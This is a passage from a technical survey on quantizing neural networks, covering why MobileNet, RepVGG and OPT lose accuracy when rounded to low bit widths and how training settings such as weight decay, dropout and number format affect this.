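A network trained with QAT for one bit width can perform badly at another. On ImageNet, the ResNet-18 that Alizadeh and colleagues trained for 8 bits scored 0.13% at 4 bits and 60.18% at 6 bits, where the ordinary network scored 63.80%. The gradient penalty doesn't target a particular width, but the penalised network is usually less accurate at each width than a network trained with QAT for that width. The table shows this gap in percentage points for a single penalised network.

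| Network | 8-bit weights | 6-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.54 | 0.47 | 3.80 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.40 | 2.32 | 2.36 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.14 | 3.24 | 57.28 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet, stronger penalty | 6.30 | 8.44 | 2.18 |

On ImageNet, neither strength of the gradient penalty works well at all three widths. The penalty is also not always better than QAT when the same weights are used at several widths. The CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained with QAT for 6-bit weights reached 90.77% accuracy at 6 bits and 88.17% at 4 bits, compared with 88.45% and 87.62% with the penalty. It can also run on 8-bit hardware without change, since 6-bit values fit in 8 bits. But the VGG network trained with QAT for 6-bit weights fell to 39.56% at 4 bits, while the penalised one reached 85.99%.

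The kurtosis penalty comes closer to producing one set of weights that can be used at several bit widths. A single ResNet-18 from Shkolnik and colleagues scored 70.0% at 6 bits and 66.9% at 4. Networks they trained specifically for each width, with both QAT and the kurtosis penalty, reached 70.1% and 69.3%. For MobileNet-V2 at 4 bits, Park and colleagues reached 69.87% with their training method and QDrop, compared with 70.46% with QAT. However, QDrop needs a separate calibration for each width.

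The kurtosis penalty did less well in Gupta, Fournarakis and colleagues (2022), *Quantization Robust Federated Learning for Efficient Inference on Heterogeneous Devices*. In federated learning, many devices train a shared network on their own data, and their hardware may support different bit widths. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered a ResNet-20's accuracy from 68.44% to 68.12% with 4-bit weights and raised it from 28.02% to 31.28% with 2-bit weights. QAT for 2 bits reached 72.64% with 2-bit weights but only 29.06% without rounding. Simulating a varying bit width during training kept accuracy above 72% from 2 to 32 bits.

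## Convolutional designs that lose accuracy when rounded

After ordinary training, MobileNetV2 lost far more accuracy than ResNet-50 when its weights were rounded to 3 bits. With a simple quantizer, MobileNets fail even at 8 bits, and so does RepVGG, a fast image classifier. In both designs, engineers merge some other operations into the convolution weights before rounding to simplify the network, so the quantizer rounds slightly different weights from the ones that training adjusted. The merge doesn't change what the network computes, but it can leave the weights with very uneven ranges.

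### Depthwise convolution and folded normalisation

A convolutional network represents an image as a stack of grids of numbers, called channels. In an ordinary 3×3 convolution, each output channel has a filter that reads a 3×3 neighbourhood in every input channel. With 128 input and 128 output channels, this takes 128 × 128 × 9 = 147,456 weights. *MobileNets* (Howard, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) introduced networks for phones built from a pair of operations with fewer weights. A depthwise convolution gives each channel a 3×3 filter that reads only that channel, which takes 128 × 9 = 1,152 weights. A pointwise convolution then mixes the channels with 1×1 filters, which takes 128 × 128 = 16,384 weights. Together they need about an eighth as many weights as the ordinary convolution.

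Batch normalisation follows each convolution. After training, its stored means and variances are constants, so engineers can fold it into the convolution before it. Folding multiplies all the weights W of a channel by one number, α:

W_folded = α · W, where α = γ / √(σ² + ε).

Here γ is a learned scale, σ² is the channel's stored variance, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. (GroupNorm, which had a smaller drop than batch normalisation in ResNet-18, doesn't allow this, because its statistics change with every image.)

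A channel that hardly varies has a tiny σ² and therefore a large α. With ε = 0.001, α is about 32γ for a channel with no variance and about γ for one with a variance of 1. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Quantization-Friendly Separable Convolution for MobileNets*, found six such outliers among the 32 channels of MobileNetV1's first depthwise layer. The six channels carried no information, but they set the quantization step for the other 26. Rounding weights and activations to 8 bits lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy from 70.50% to 1.80%. The accuracy of InceptionV3, which uses ordinary convolutions, fell only from 78.00% to 76.92%.

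Sheng and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing each zero variance with the average variance of the layer's other channels. 8-bit accuracy rose to 45.73% without retraining, which recovered almost two thirds of the lost accuracy. Because the change affected only channels that carried no information, this is strong evidence that the shared range caused most of the drop. *Low Power Inference for On-Device Visual Recognition with a Quantization-Friendly Solution* (2019) identified the same cause in MobileNetV2.

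### Two channels with ranges of 10 and 0.1

Suppose the largest weight is 10 in one channel and 0.1 in another. If they share an 8-bit scale, the step is 10 / 127 = 0.079, so every weight in the small channel rounds to −0.079, 0 or 0.079. If the small channel has its own scale, its step is 0.1 / 127 = 0.00079. The table shows four of the small channel's weights.

| Original weight | 8-bit, shared scale | 8-bit, own scale | 4-bit, shared scale | 4-bit, own scale |
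|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 0.079 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.060 | 0.079 | 0.060 | 0 | 0.057 |
| −0.030 | 0 | −0.030 | 0 | −0.029 |
| 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.014 |

Giving each channel its own scale leaves the large channel's step unchanged, so that channel loses no precision. In the small channel, it reduces the step by a factor of 100 and the error variance by a factor of 10,000. Four bits with a separate scale represent the small channel more accurately than eight bits with a shared scale.

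A channel with small weights may matter as much as one with large weights, because the next layer can multiply its output by large weights.

### Repairs to MobileNet

Sheng and colleagues removed the batch normalisation and ReLU6 (a version of ReLU that caps its output at 6) that followed the depthwise convolutions. They replaced the remaining ReLU6 functions with ReLU and retrained the network with weight decay on the depthwise layers.

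| MobileNetV1 design | 8-bit accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.80% |
| No batch normalisation or ReLU6 after depthwise layers | 61.50% |
| ReLU in place of the other ReLU6 functions | 67.80% |
| Weight decay on depthwise layers | 68.03% |

The final network had 70.77% accuracy before rounding, so it still lost 2.7 points. The study doesn't report how much accuracy varied between training runs, so the last gain of 0.23 points is too small to credit to weight decay.

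Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues (2019), in *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction*, repaired MobileNetV2 without training it again. Their main tool, weight equalisation, uses the freedom to rescale neighbouring ReLU layers, one channel at a time. It divides a channel's weights and offset by s and multiplies the next layer's weights for that channel by s. If r₁ is the range of the channel's weights in the first layer and r₂ is the range of the weights that read it in the second, they set

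s = √(r₁ / r₂),

which makes both ranges equal to √(r₁r₂).

In the two-channel example, suppose the next layer's weights have a range of 0.1 for the large channel and 10 for the small one. Equalisation then gives every channel a range of 1 in both layers. If the next layer's ranges both start at 1, the first layer's ranges become 3.2 and 0.32. They now differ by a factor of 10 instead of 100, but the next layer's ranges also come to differ by a factor of 10. The method therefore goes through the connected layers repeatedly until the ranges stop changing.

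The method also replaces ReLU6 with ReLU, because ReLU6's fixed cap would interfere with the rescaling. Dividing by an s below one enlarges a channel's offset and can widen the range of its activations, so the method moves part of any large offset into the next layer. Rounding can also shift a channel's average output, especially in a depthwise layer, where each output depends on only nine weights and their rounding errors may not cancel. Bias correction estimates this shift and subtracts it from the offset.

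| MobileNetV2, steps added in turn | Before rounding | 8-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.72% | 0.12% |
| ReLU in place of ReLU6 | 71.70% | 0.11% |
| Weight equalisation | 71.70% | 69.91% |
| Large offsets moved | 71.57% | 70.92% |
| Bias correction | 71.57% | 71.19% |

Equalisation recovers nearly 70 points of accuracy by changing the weights without changing the function they compute. MobileNetV2's problem at 8 bits is therefore how its weights are scaled across layers, not the function it learned.

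Bias correction also works well with clipping, a much cruder way to handle outliers. At 8 bits, clipping every folded weight to between −15 and 15 gave only 2.55% accuracy, but adding bias correction raised this to 70.43%. Bias correction alone gave 52.02%.

### What a finer quantizer recovers

Separate scales for each channel are a simpler remedy, where the hardware supports them. They also cancel the effect of folding on weight rounding, since α multiplies a channel's weights and its step equally. Krishnamoorthi (2018), in *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference*, compared shared and separate scales on ImageNet, with 8-bit activations throughout:

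| Network | Before rounding | 8-bit weights, one scale per tensor | 8-bit weights, one per channel | 4-bit weights, one per channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1 | 70.9% | 0.1% | 59.1% | 0.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9% | 0.1% | 69.8% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50 v1 | 75.2% | 75.0% | 75.1% | 54% |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 75.6% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 72% |
| Inception-v3 | 78.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 71% |

The per-channel grids in the table are symmetric around zero. When Krishnamoorthi let each channel's grid run from its smallest weight to its largest, 8-bit MobileNetV1 reached 70.3% accuracy. Rounding only the activations gave 70.8%, so the weights caused nearly all of the original drop in accuracy.

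At 8 bits, the gap between MobileNets and the other networks therefore depends almost entirely on the quantizer. At 4 bits, separate scales still raise the accuracy of ResNet-50 v1 from 0.2% to 54% and Inception-v3 from 50% to 71%, but the MobileNets fall to chance level even with separate scales. Better rounding methods have since lowered the bit width at which MobileNets fail, but they haven't eliminated the problem. *Efficient Tuning Before Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization for Stochastic Gradient Descent-optimized Models* (2026) reports that MobileNetV2 with 2-bit weights and activations reached only 20.63% on CIFAR-100 with QDrop, and 23.89% with extra tuning beforehand.

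Well-known networks differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to isolate the effect of depthwise convolution. In *Do All MobileNets Quantize Poorly?*, Yun and Wong (2021) trained small CIFAR-10 networks with the same layers and numbers of channels but either ordinary or depthwise-separable convolutions. They trained four versions of each, varying how the initial random weights were drawn and whether batch normalisation had a learned scale. Rounding weights and activations to 8 bits, with one scale per tensor, lowered accuracy by 3.3 to 9.0 percentage points in the ordinary networks and 9.4 to 32.7 in the separable ones.

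Depthwise convolution is a likely cause, but the separable networks also had fewer weights and were about eight points less accurate before rounding. The five trials behind each average used the same training run and differed only in their calibration images. One separable network averaged 45.43% accuracy after rounding, with a standard deviation of 20.53 points across calibration sets. Initialisation may also matter, since changing it alone cut one ordinary network's accuracy loss from 9.0 points to 3.3.

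Yun and Wong quantized two networks that had almost equal accuracy on ImageNet. VGG-19, a much larger network built from ordinary convolutions, fell from 71.00% to 64.9%, while MobileNetV1 fell from 71.04% to 3.0%.

### How RepVGG merges its branches

RepVGG is a sharper test of the influence of training, because its final form is an ordinary network that developers can also train directly. The design, introduced in *RepVGG* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), trains with parallel branches and runs as a plain stack of 3×3 convolutions. During training, each block adds the outputs of a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution and an identity branch, which passes its input through unchanged. Each branch has its own batch normalisation. The extra branches improve accuracy, and removing them afterwards makes the network fast.

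The merge first folds normalisation into each branch, which gives the branches scales α₃, α₁ and α₀. A 1×1 filter does the same as a 3×3 filter with zeros everywhere except the centre. The identity branch is a 1×1 convolution too, with a weight of 1 from each channel to itself and 0 elsewhere. The three branches therefore add up to a single set of weights:

W = α₃W₃ + α₁W₁ + α₀I.

In this sum, W₁ and I affect only the centre of each filter. The merged network computes the same function as the branched one, but Chu, Li and Zhang (2022) found in *Make RepVGG Greater Again* that rounding greatly reduces its accuracy. With 8-bit weights and activations, the ImageNet accuracy of the smallest version, RepVGG-A0, fell from 72.2% to 50.3%. That of a larger version, RepVGG-B1, fell from 78.4% to 3.4%, so larger networks do not always tolerate rounding better.

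Part of the risk comes from the identity branch. Its input has already passed through ReLU, so a channel can be zero for every image. Such a channel has zero variance, so with ε = 0.00001, α₀ is about 316γ. α₀ goes directly into the merged weights, and weight decay doesn't limit it because it multiplies a fixed 1. In one RepVGG-A0 trained with ordinary weight decay, the largest merged weights in two layers were 692 and 1,477, almost entirely from the identity branch. *Outlier-Aware Training for Low-Bit Quantization of Structural Re-Parameterized Networks* (2024) traced RepVGG's weight outliers to the same branch.

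The original RepVGG recipe has no such outliers, because it uses a custom weight-decay term:

‖W_eq‖² / (‖α₃‖² + ‖α₁‖²),

where W_eq stands for the merged weights. According to Chu and colleagues, this keeps the weights in a narrow range but widens the activations, because training can also lower the term by raising α₃ and α₁, which amplify the branches' outputs. However, the code they print treats α₃ and α₁ as constants when it computes gradients, so the term can't push them up directly. The denominator does affect how strongly the decay acts on the weights. Removing it raised 8-bit accuracy from 50.3% to 61.2%, so the term evidently does harm, even if the mechanism is uncertain.

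### Four changes to RepVGG

Chu and colleagues made four changes to RepVGG-A0 and retrained it after each one:

| Changes, added in turn | Before rounding | 8-bit | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with custom weight decay | 72.2% | 50.3% | 21.9 |
| Ordinary weight decay | 71.7% | 61.6% | 10.1 |
| No normalisation in the identity branch | 70.7% | 62.5% | 8.2 |
| No normalisation in the 1×1 branch | 70.1% | 69.5% | 0.6 |
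| Normalisation after the branches are added | 72.2% | 70.4% | 1.8 |

The second change removes the huge outliers but raises 8-bit accuracy by only 0.9 points. The quantizer probably used a separate scale for each channel, which would have limited the rounding error to the channels with outliers. With a single scale per layer, a weight of 1,477 would make the step 11.6 and round almost all the other weights in its layer to zero, yet the network with these outliers scored 61.6%.

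Removing normalisation from the 1×1 branch helped far more. It worked almost as well when it was the only change to the original network, which then lost 0.9 points at 8 bits, from 70.4% to 69.5%. Chu and colleagues attribute this to the learned offsets of the 3×3 and 1×1 branches, which start at zero and receive the same gradient. The offsets therefore stay equal throughout training, which supposedly widens the spread of the branches' sum. This can only be part of the reason, because keeping normalisation in the 1×1 branch without its learned scale and offset also breaks the equality, but gave 65.5% at 8 bits, compared with 62.5% for full normalisation and 69.5% for none.

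The most informative comparison is with a plain network that has the same layout as the merged RepVGG-A0 but never had branches. Its accuracy fell only from 70.4% to 70.1%. The two networks have the same architecture when the quantizer rounds them, so the difference of more than 21 points in accuracy loss comes from how they were trained. Two separately trained copies of the original RepVGG-A0 lost 20.2 and 21.9 points, a far smaller difference.

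Ding, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Re-parameterizing Your Optimizers rather than Architectures*, attribute the loss to the merge itself. They avoid it by training the plain network directly and multiplying its gradients by constants that imitate the effect of the branches. When Chu and colleagues tested this method, the published B1 network lost only 2.6 points, but the A0 and B0 networks they trained themselves lost 5.5 and 11.2. They had trouble finding good constants for these two sizes, but their results show that avoiding the merge doesn't guarantee that a network will stay accurate when rounded. With all four changes, RepVGG lost less than two points at every size they tested.

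### How current designs rank

Población-Criado, Garcia-Gasulla and Quinones (2026), in *RAMP*, rounded the weights and activations of four networks to 8 bits: two established convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0), a newer one (ConvNeXt-Tiny) and a small vision transformer (TinyViT). The task was to recognise AI-generated images, which depends on finer detail than ordinary classification. The table shows accuracy on two processors.

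| Network | Before rounding | 8-bit, Apple M1 | 8-bit, Raspberry Pi 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 61.3% |
| TinyViT | 97.5% | 63.2% | 69.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 97.2% | 55.0% | 33.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 96.6% | 29.6% | 26.9% |

ResNet-18 loses the least accuracy and EfficientNet-B0 the most on both processors. But ResNet-18 was by far the least accurate before rounding, and TinyViT still beats it after losing about 30 points. ConvNeXt-Tiny's accuracy differs by 22 points between the processors, so the loss depends on the processor as well as the architecture. DenseNet-121's large loss also depended on the conversion tool. Población-Criado and colleagues don't specify whether channels shared a scale, which could change the ranking considerably.

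Two other studies from 2026 had partly different results. *Empowering On-Device Model Adaptation with an Edge AI Inference Accelerator* (2026) also found that ResNet18 tolerates 8-bit rounding fairly well, and that MobileNetV3 and FastViT-SA12, which uses self-attention, are more vulnerable. But it found EfficientNet-Lite robust. This variant replaces EfficientNet's smooth activation function with ReLU6, so the smooth function may account for some of EfficientNet-B0's collapse. In *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026), ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 73.0% to 66.5%, about as large a drop as for the transformer ViT-B/16, so a residual network is evidently not always a safe choice. Wide ResNet-50 and VGG-16 lost only one or two points. The ranking of these networks is uncertain, because the test sets had just 384 images per seed and ResNet-50's accuracy before rounding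 had a standard deviation of 3.1 points across three seeds.

In the networks whose accuracy collapsed, a minority of layers caused most of the drop. Población-Criado and colleagues rounded one layer at a time, measured how much the output probabilities changed, and left the most sensitive layers at full precision. This restored accuracy to at least 95.1% for EfficientNet-B0 and at least 97.3% for TinyViT. The curvature-based score from HAWQ-V2, which had ranked the blocks of two ResNet-50s well, was much less reliable for choosing which layers to leave unrounded. On the Raspberry Pi, using it to choose layers gave 97.0% accuracy for ConvNeXt-Tiny but only 34.1% for EfficientNet-B0.

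## Weight decay, dropout and number format in a 6-billion-parameter language model

In 2022, quantizing two large language models raised a puzzle like MobileNet's. OPT-175B, from Meta, and BLOOM-176B, from the BigScience collaboration, are almost the same size and similar in design. In *SmoothQuant*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022) rounded the weights and activations of both to 8 bits and measured average accuracy on four language tests. OPT's accuracy fell from 71.6% to 32.3%, close to guessing, while BLOOM's fell only from 68.2% to 64.2%. The usual explanation for failures like OPT's was that very large activations appear once a language model grows past a certain size. BLOOM's small loss suggested that training also matters.

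### How a few large activations spoil an 8-bit grid

Outliers in language models occur in a few dimensions, or entries, of the hidden state. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found in *LLM.int8()* that the most common outlier dimension in one 13-billion-parameter model typically had a value near −58, while ordinary dimensions usually stayed between −3.5 and 3.5. If the largest magnitude is 63.5, the 8-bit step is 0.5, so values in the ordinary range share 15 of the 255 levels.

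Giving each token its own scale hardly helps, because the same few dimensions are large for almost every token. A separate scale for each hidden dimension does help. With 8-bit activations, OPT-66B scored 32.9% with one scale per token and 69.4% with one per dimension, compared with 69.5% before rounding. But this arrangement does not suit fast integer hardware. A layer computes each output as a sum over hidden dimensions, Σ xᵢwᵢ. If all the activations xᵢ share a step s and all the weights wᵢ share a step t, the processor can add up products of integers and multiply the total by st once:

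Σ xᵢwᵢ ≈ st · Σ qᵢpᵢ,

where qᵢ and pᵢ are the integers. If every dimension has its own step sᵢ, the steps stay inside the sum and the shortcut is lost.

SmoothQuant avoids this by applying the idea behind weight equalisation to activations. Before rounding, it shifts scale from the large activation dimensions into the matching weights. OPT-175B then scored 71.1% at 8 bits, so its problem, like MobileNetV2's, was mainly scaling.

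### The claim that outliers emerge with scale

Dettmers and colleagues counted a hidden dimension as an outlier if its magnitude reached 6 in at least 25% of layers and 6% of token positions. As models grew from 6 to 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers affected jumped from 62% to 100%, and the share of token positions from 28% to 75%. Ordinary 8-bit rounding began to fail at about the same size. Setting at most seven outlier dimensions to zero raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, compared with 0.1% for seven random dimensions.

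The jump in outliers between the 6-billion and 6.7-billion-parameter models may be less sudden than it looks. The smaller model is EleutherAI's GPT-J, while the larger belongs to a family that Meta trained with different software and data. The next smaller model in Meta's family has 2.7 billion parameters, so the change could have come anywhere between those two sizes. Outliers affected more layers and positions in the 1.3-billion model than in the 2.7-billion one. When Dettmers and colleagues plotted outliers against perplexity instead of size, the increase was smooth, and they suggested that size is only one of several causes.

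### Eleven versions of one model

Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, tested whether training choices affect a model's sensitivity to quantization. They trained a 6-billion-parameter model from scratch many times, for up to 75,000 steps, keeping the architecture fixed and varying four settings.

Weight decay was 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001. At each step, weight decay in the AdamW optimiser multiplies a weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting. The learning rate peaked at 0.00012. If it had stayed there for all 75,000 steps and gradient updates had not counteracted the decay, a setting of 0.1 would have shrunk a weight to 41% of its original size, and a setting of 0.001 to 99%. The lowest setting is therefore close to no weight decay.

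Gradient clipping limits the size of a single update by scaling any gradient vector longer than a threshold, here 1, down to that length. Dropout randomly sets activations to zero during training, with a probability of 0, 0.1, 0.4 or 0.8.

The last setting was the 16-bit format used for most calculations during training. The older format, fp16, has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits, while bf16 has 8 and 7. So fp16 is more precise but has a much narrower range. Numbers above 65,504 overflow in fp16, and numbers much below 0.0000001 become zero.

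After training, Ahmadian and colleagues rounded weights and activations to 8 bits, with one scale per token and one per output of each layer. They scored every model on eight tests, including LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. They divided each change in score by the score before rounding and averaged the results. Models in the table used bf16 and no dropout unless noted.

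| Training | Average before | Average after | Mean relative change | LAMBADA, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay 0.1, no clipping | 65.99 | 65.90 | −0.09% | +1.10 |
| Decay 0.01, no clipping | 65.92 | 65.71 | −0.26% | +1.13 |
| Decay 0.001, no clipping | 66.21 | 65.38 | −1.36% | −3.01 |
| Decay 0.1, clipping | 65.93 | 66.11 | +0.32% | +0.72 |
| Decay 0.01, clipping | 65.42 | 65.90 | +0.77% | +1.79 |
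| Decay 0.001, clipping | 65.37 | 65.65 | +0.41% | +0.68 |
| Decay 0.1, clipping, dropout 0.1 | 64.96 | 65.14 | +0.31% | +1.12 |
| Decay 0.1, clipping, dropout 0.4 | 64.17 | 63.98 | −0.27% | +0.71 |
| Decay 0.1, clipping, dropout 0.8 | 51.17 | 50.93 | −0.57% | −0.60 |
| Decay 0.1, clipping, fp16 | 64.89 | 64.40 | −0.76% | −0.09 |
| Decay 0.01, clipping, fp16 | 64.91 | 63.87 | −1.73% | −4.29 |

Without gradient clipping, raising weight decay from 0.001 to 0.1 cut the degradation caused by quantization from 1.36% to 0.09%. At a weight decay of 0.001, gradient clipping removed the degradation. More dropout increased the degradation, and fp16 led to more of it than bf16 at both levels of weight decay. Ahmadian and colleagues therefore recommend a weight decay of 0.1, gradient clipping at 1, no dropout and bf16.

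The benefit of weight decay depends on the other training settings. With clipping and bf16, all three levels of decay gave slightly higher scores after rounding, with no consistent trend across the levels. Weight decay seems to help when another setting, such as unclipped gradients or fp16, is already causing problems.

### How firm the differences are

Ahmadian and colleagues trained 17 models. The eleven in the table, the fully trained models and a test of position encodings account for roughly that number, so few, if any, could have been repeated runs, and they report no variation between seeds. The effects are also small. After rounding, every model had an average score between 63 and 67, except the one with a dropout of 0.8, which already scored poorly before rounding.

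LAMBADA accounts for nearly half of the degradation at a weight decay of 0.001 without clipping. On the other seven tests, the mean losses are 0.39%, 0.57% and 0.82% for decays of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Lower decay still goes with greater loss, but the gap between the highest and lowest decays is only a third as large as when LAMBADA is included.

The result for fp16 with a decay of 0.1 is weaker still. Leaving out one test, on which the score fell from 67 to 64, reduces the loss from 0.76% to 0.23%. That test has only 100 questions, so each question moves the eight-test mean by almost 0.2 percentage points.

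The best-supported result is that the model trained in fp16 with a weight decay of 0.01 lost accuracy on six of the eight tests after quantization. It lost 1.2 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, while no other model lost as much as half a point. The evidence on dropout is thin, because a rate of 0.1 did no more harm than no dropout, and the trend depends on rates of 0.4 and 0.8, which few people would choose for a language model.

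The models were also far from fully trained. With 256 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens per step, 75,000 steps cover about 39 billion tokens, or 6.5 per parameter. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found that about 20 per parameter makes the best use of computing power. Ahmadian and colleagues defend the use of early checkpoints by comparing the number formats at several points in training. Degradation grew as training continued, but the disadvantage of fp16 was already visible by 15,000 steps for the model with low weight decay.

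Early results may miss later changes. With the recommended recipe, rounding raised scores by 0.32% at 75,000 steps. When Ahmadian and colleagues used the recipe to train a 6-billion-parameter model for more than 200,000 steps, the scores they list imply that rounding lowered them by 0.64% on average. Half of that drop comes from two questions on the 100-question test, but the shift from gain to drop, almost one percentage point, is still as large as many of the differences between recipes. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that rounding error and loss diverge once the learning rate decays, so recipes that look alike in mid-training may differ by the end.

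### Activation and weight statistics

Ahmadian and colleagues looked for the cause in the layer that prepares the inputs to attention, the operation that lets tokens exchange information. They compared the fp16 and bf16 models trained with a weight decay of 0.01, mainly in a block halfway through the network. The typical error from rounding the activations was 6.9 times as large in the fp16 model. The layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weights can stretch an input, was 4 times as large. Together, these differences make the upper bound on the error in the layer's output about 28 times as large. The actual error can be far below that bound, and the fp16 model's scores fell by less than 2%.

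They also examined the normalisation step before this layer, which rescales each token's vector and then multiplies every hidden dimension by a learned gain. Unequal gains can turn a moderately large dimension into an outlier. The gains varied twice as much in the fp16 model, which fits this account. (Whether weight decay should apply to these gains at all is a separate design choice.)

The published models fit this explanation less well. In the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT, every gain is exactly 1, yet the activation error was 27.7 times that of the recommended 6-billion model. BLOOM-7.1B's gains varied 5 times as much as the recommended model's, although BLOOM is the sturdier family. Uneven gains are therefore neither necessary for large rounding errors nor enough to make a model fragile. Overall scale does not explain OPT's error either, since its activations were only 1.8 times as spread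 out as the recommended model's.

The number of outliers did not predict sensitivity. By the definition of Dettmers and colleagues, neither the 6-billion-parameter variants nor the fully trained models had any. With the threshold lowered from 6 to 4.2, the only 6-billion-parameter variant with outliers was the fp16 model with low weight decay, which was also the most sensitive. But with a threshold that adapts to each token's spread, the models without clipping had two outlier dimensions at a weight decay of 0.1, none at 0.01 and two at 0.001, while their degradation rose steadily as weight decay fell.

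Ahmadian and colleagues attribute fp16's effect to numerical stability, particularly to small numbers becoming zero. Their fp16 runs would not converge until they computed the normalisation in 32 bits. *Cerebras-GPT* also found bf16 more stable, because of its wider range. Neither observation links particular numerical errors during training to the larger activations afterwards, so the mechanism remains a hypothesis.

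### The recommended recipe at up to 52 billion parameters

To test whether the recipe works at larger sizes, Ahmadian and colleagues used it to train four models for more than 200,000 steps each. They quantized the models in two ways, rounding both weights and activations to 8 bits (W8A8) or weights alone to 4 bits.

| Parameters | Average, 16-bit | Average, W8A8 | Average, 4-bit weights | LAMBADA, 16-bit | LAMBADA, 4-bit weights |
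|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 59.36 | 58.85 | 55.93 | 48.80 | 37.71 |
| 6 billion | 72.67 | 72.18 | 66.74 | 70.50 | 55.40 |
| 13 billion | 72.83 | 72.59 | 65.92 | 70.81 | 46.05 |
| 52 billion | 77.31 | 77.39 | 73.72 | 75.47 | 66.85 |

The study reports inconsistent results for its largest model, which has 52 billion parameters. It gives the degradation at 8 bits as 0.24% in one place and 0.26% in another, but elsewhere reports an improvement of 0.08%, which agrees with the scores in the table. All three figures are negligible compared with the loss of about 42% that Dettmers and colleagues reported for OPT-66B. The 52-billion-parameter model tolerates simple 8-bit rounding, which clearly shows that scale alone does not make language models sensitive to quantization.

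It is weaker evidence for the individual settings. Ahmadian and colleagues did not train a 13- or 52-billion-parameter model with fp16, low weight decay or dropout, so the large models can only be compared with OPT, which differs in its data and much else. A large model with a worse recipe might have collapsed, or it might have lost 2% as the 6-billion-parameter model did.

The results are less favourable when only the weights are rounded. At 4 bits, the 13-billion-parameter model loses almost 25 points on LAMBADA even with the recommended recipe. The study gives the 52-billion-parameter model's average relative loss as 3.6%, but 3.6 is the drop in points, and the mean relative loss is about 4.6%. The study also doesn't compare recipes at 4 bits. Because much of its explanation concerns activations, its advice may not carry over to models with rounded weights and 16-bit activations.

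### What the recipe explains about OPT and BLOOM

Weight decay cannot explain why OPT and BLOOM differ, because *OPT* (2022) and *BLOOM* (2022) both report a value of 0.1. Both models used gradient clipping, and OPT's developers lowered the threshold from 1 to 0.3 during training. OPT used a dropout of 0.1 and BLOOM used none, but that difference had no effect in the controlled experiment. BLOOM also encodes token positions differently, using ALiBi. When Ahmadian and colleagues trained models with ALiBi and with two alternatives, the degradation differed by no more than 0.06 percentage points.

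The remaining explanation, which they favour, is the number format. OPT-175B was trained in fp16 and BLOOM-176B in bf16. But in the controlled experiment, the model trained in fp16 with a weight decay of 0.1 lost 0.76% of its accuracy when quantized, whereas OPT-175B lost 55%. To explain that gap, the harm from fp16 would have to grow enormously with model size or longer training, which is possible but untested.

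The smaller BLOOM models offer another check, because they trained in fp16. Frantar and colleagues rounded only the weights of both families and measured perplexity on encyclopaedia text (lower is better):

| Model | 16-bit | 4-bit, round-to-nearest | 4-bit, GPTQ | 3-bit, round-to-nearest | 3-bit, GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.10 | 11.39 | 5,800 | 14.86 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 11.37 | 12.10 | 11.73 | 17.38 | 13.47 |
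| OPT-175B | 8.34 | 10.54 | 8.37 | 7,300 | 8.68 |
| BLOOM-176B | 8.11 | 8.37 | 8.21 | 571 | 8.64 |

With 3-bit round-to-nearest, BLOOM-7.1B stays usable even though it was trained in fp16, while OPT-6.7B collapses. BLOOM-176B, the only BLOOM model trained in bf16, also collapses. Something other than the number format therefore makes the two families respond differently to weight-only rounding, possibly the data, the vocabulary or other details of the architecture.

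The choice of quantizer can also reverse which of two models is more sensitive to quantization. At 4 bits, round-to-nearest raises OPT-175B's perplexity by 2.20 and BLOOM-176B's by 0.26, but GPTQ raises them by 0.03 and 0.10. The same caution applies to Ahmadian and colleagues' comparison of their 52-billion-parameter model with BLOOM-176B. They cite another group's report that BLOOM loses 29.5% on LAMBADA with 4-bit weights. Frantar and colleagues also used 4-bit round-to-nearest, on a grid fitted to the smallest and largest weight in each row, and BLOOM lost only 0.7 points on that test.

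### Fewer bits and current recipes

Later evidence suggests that weight decay also helps with weight-only rounding, though Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found a smaller effect at 3 and 4 bits. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) examined small versions of OLMo, an open language model. Those with 4 and 8 million parameters did consistently worse after rounding when trained with a weight decay of 0.01, but models this small are a poor guide to models a thousand times larger. The study also measured several geometric properties of the models' output weights and internal vectors, but these didn't explain most of the variation in robustness.

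None of these studies includes a comparable test of dropout at 3 or 4 bits, but the question now matters much less in practice. *BLOOM* and *Cerebras-GPT* were trained without dropout, and *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) argues for leaving it out when a model sees its training data only once.

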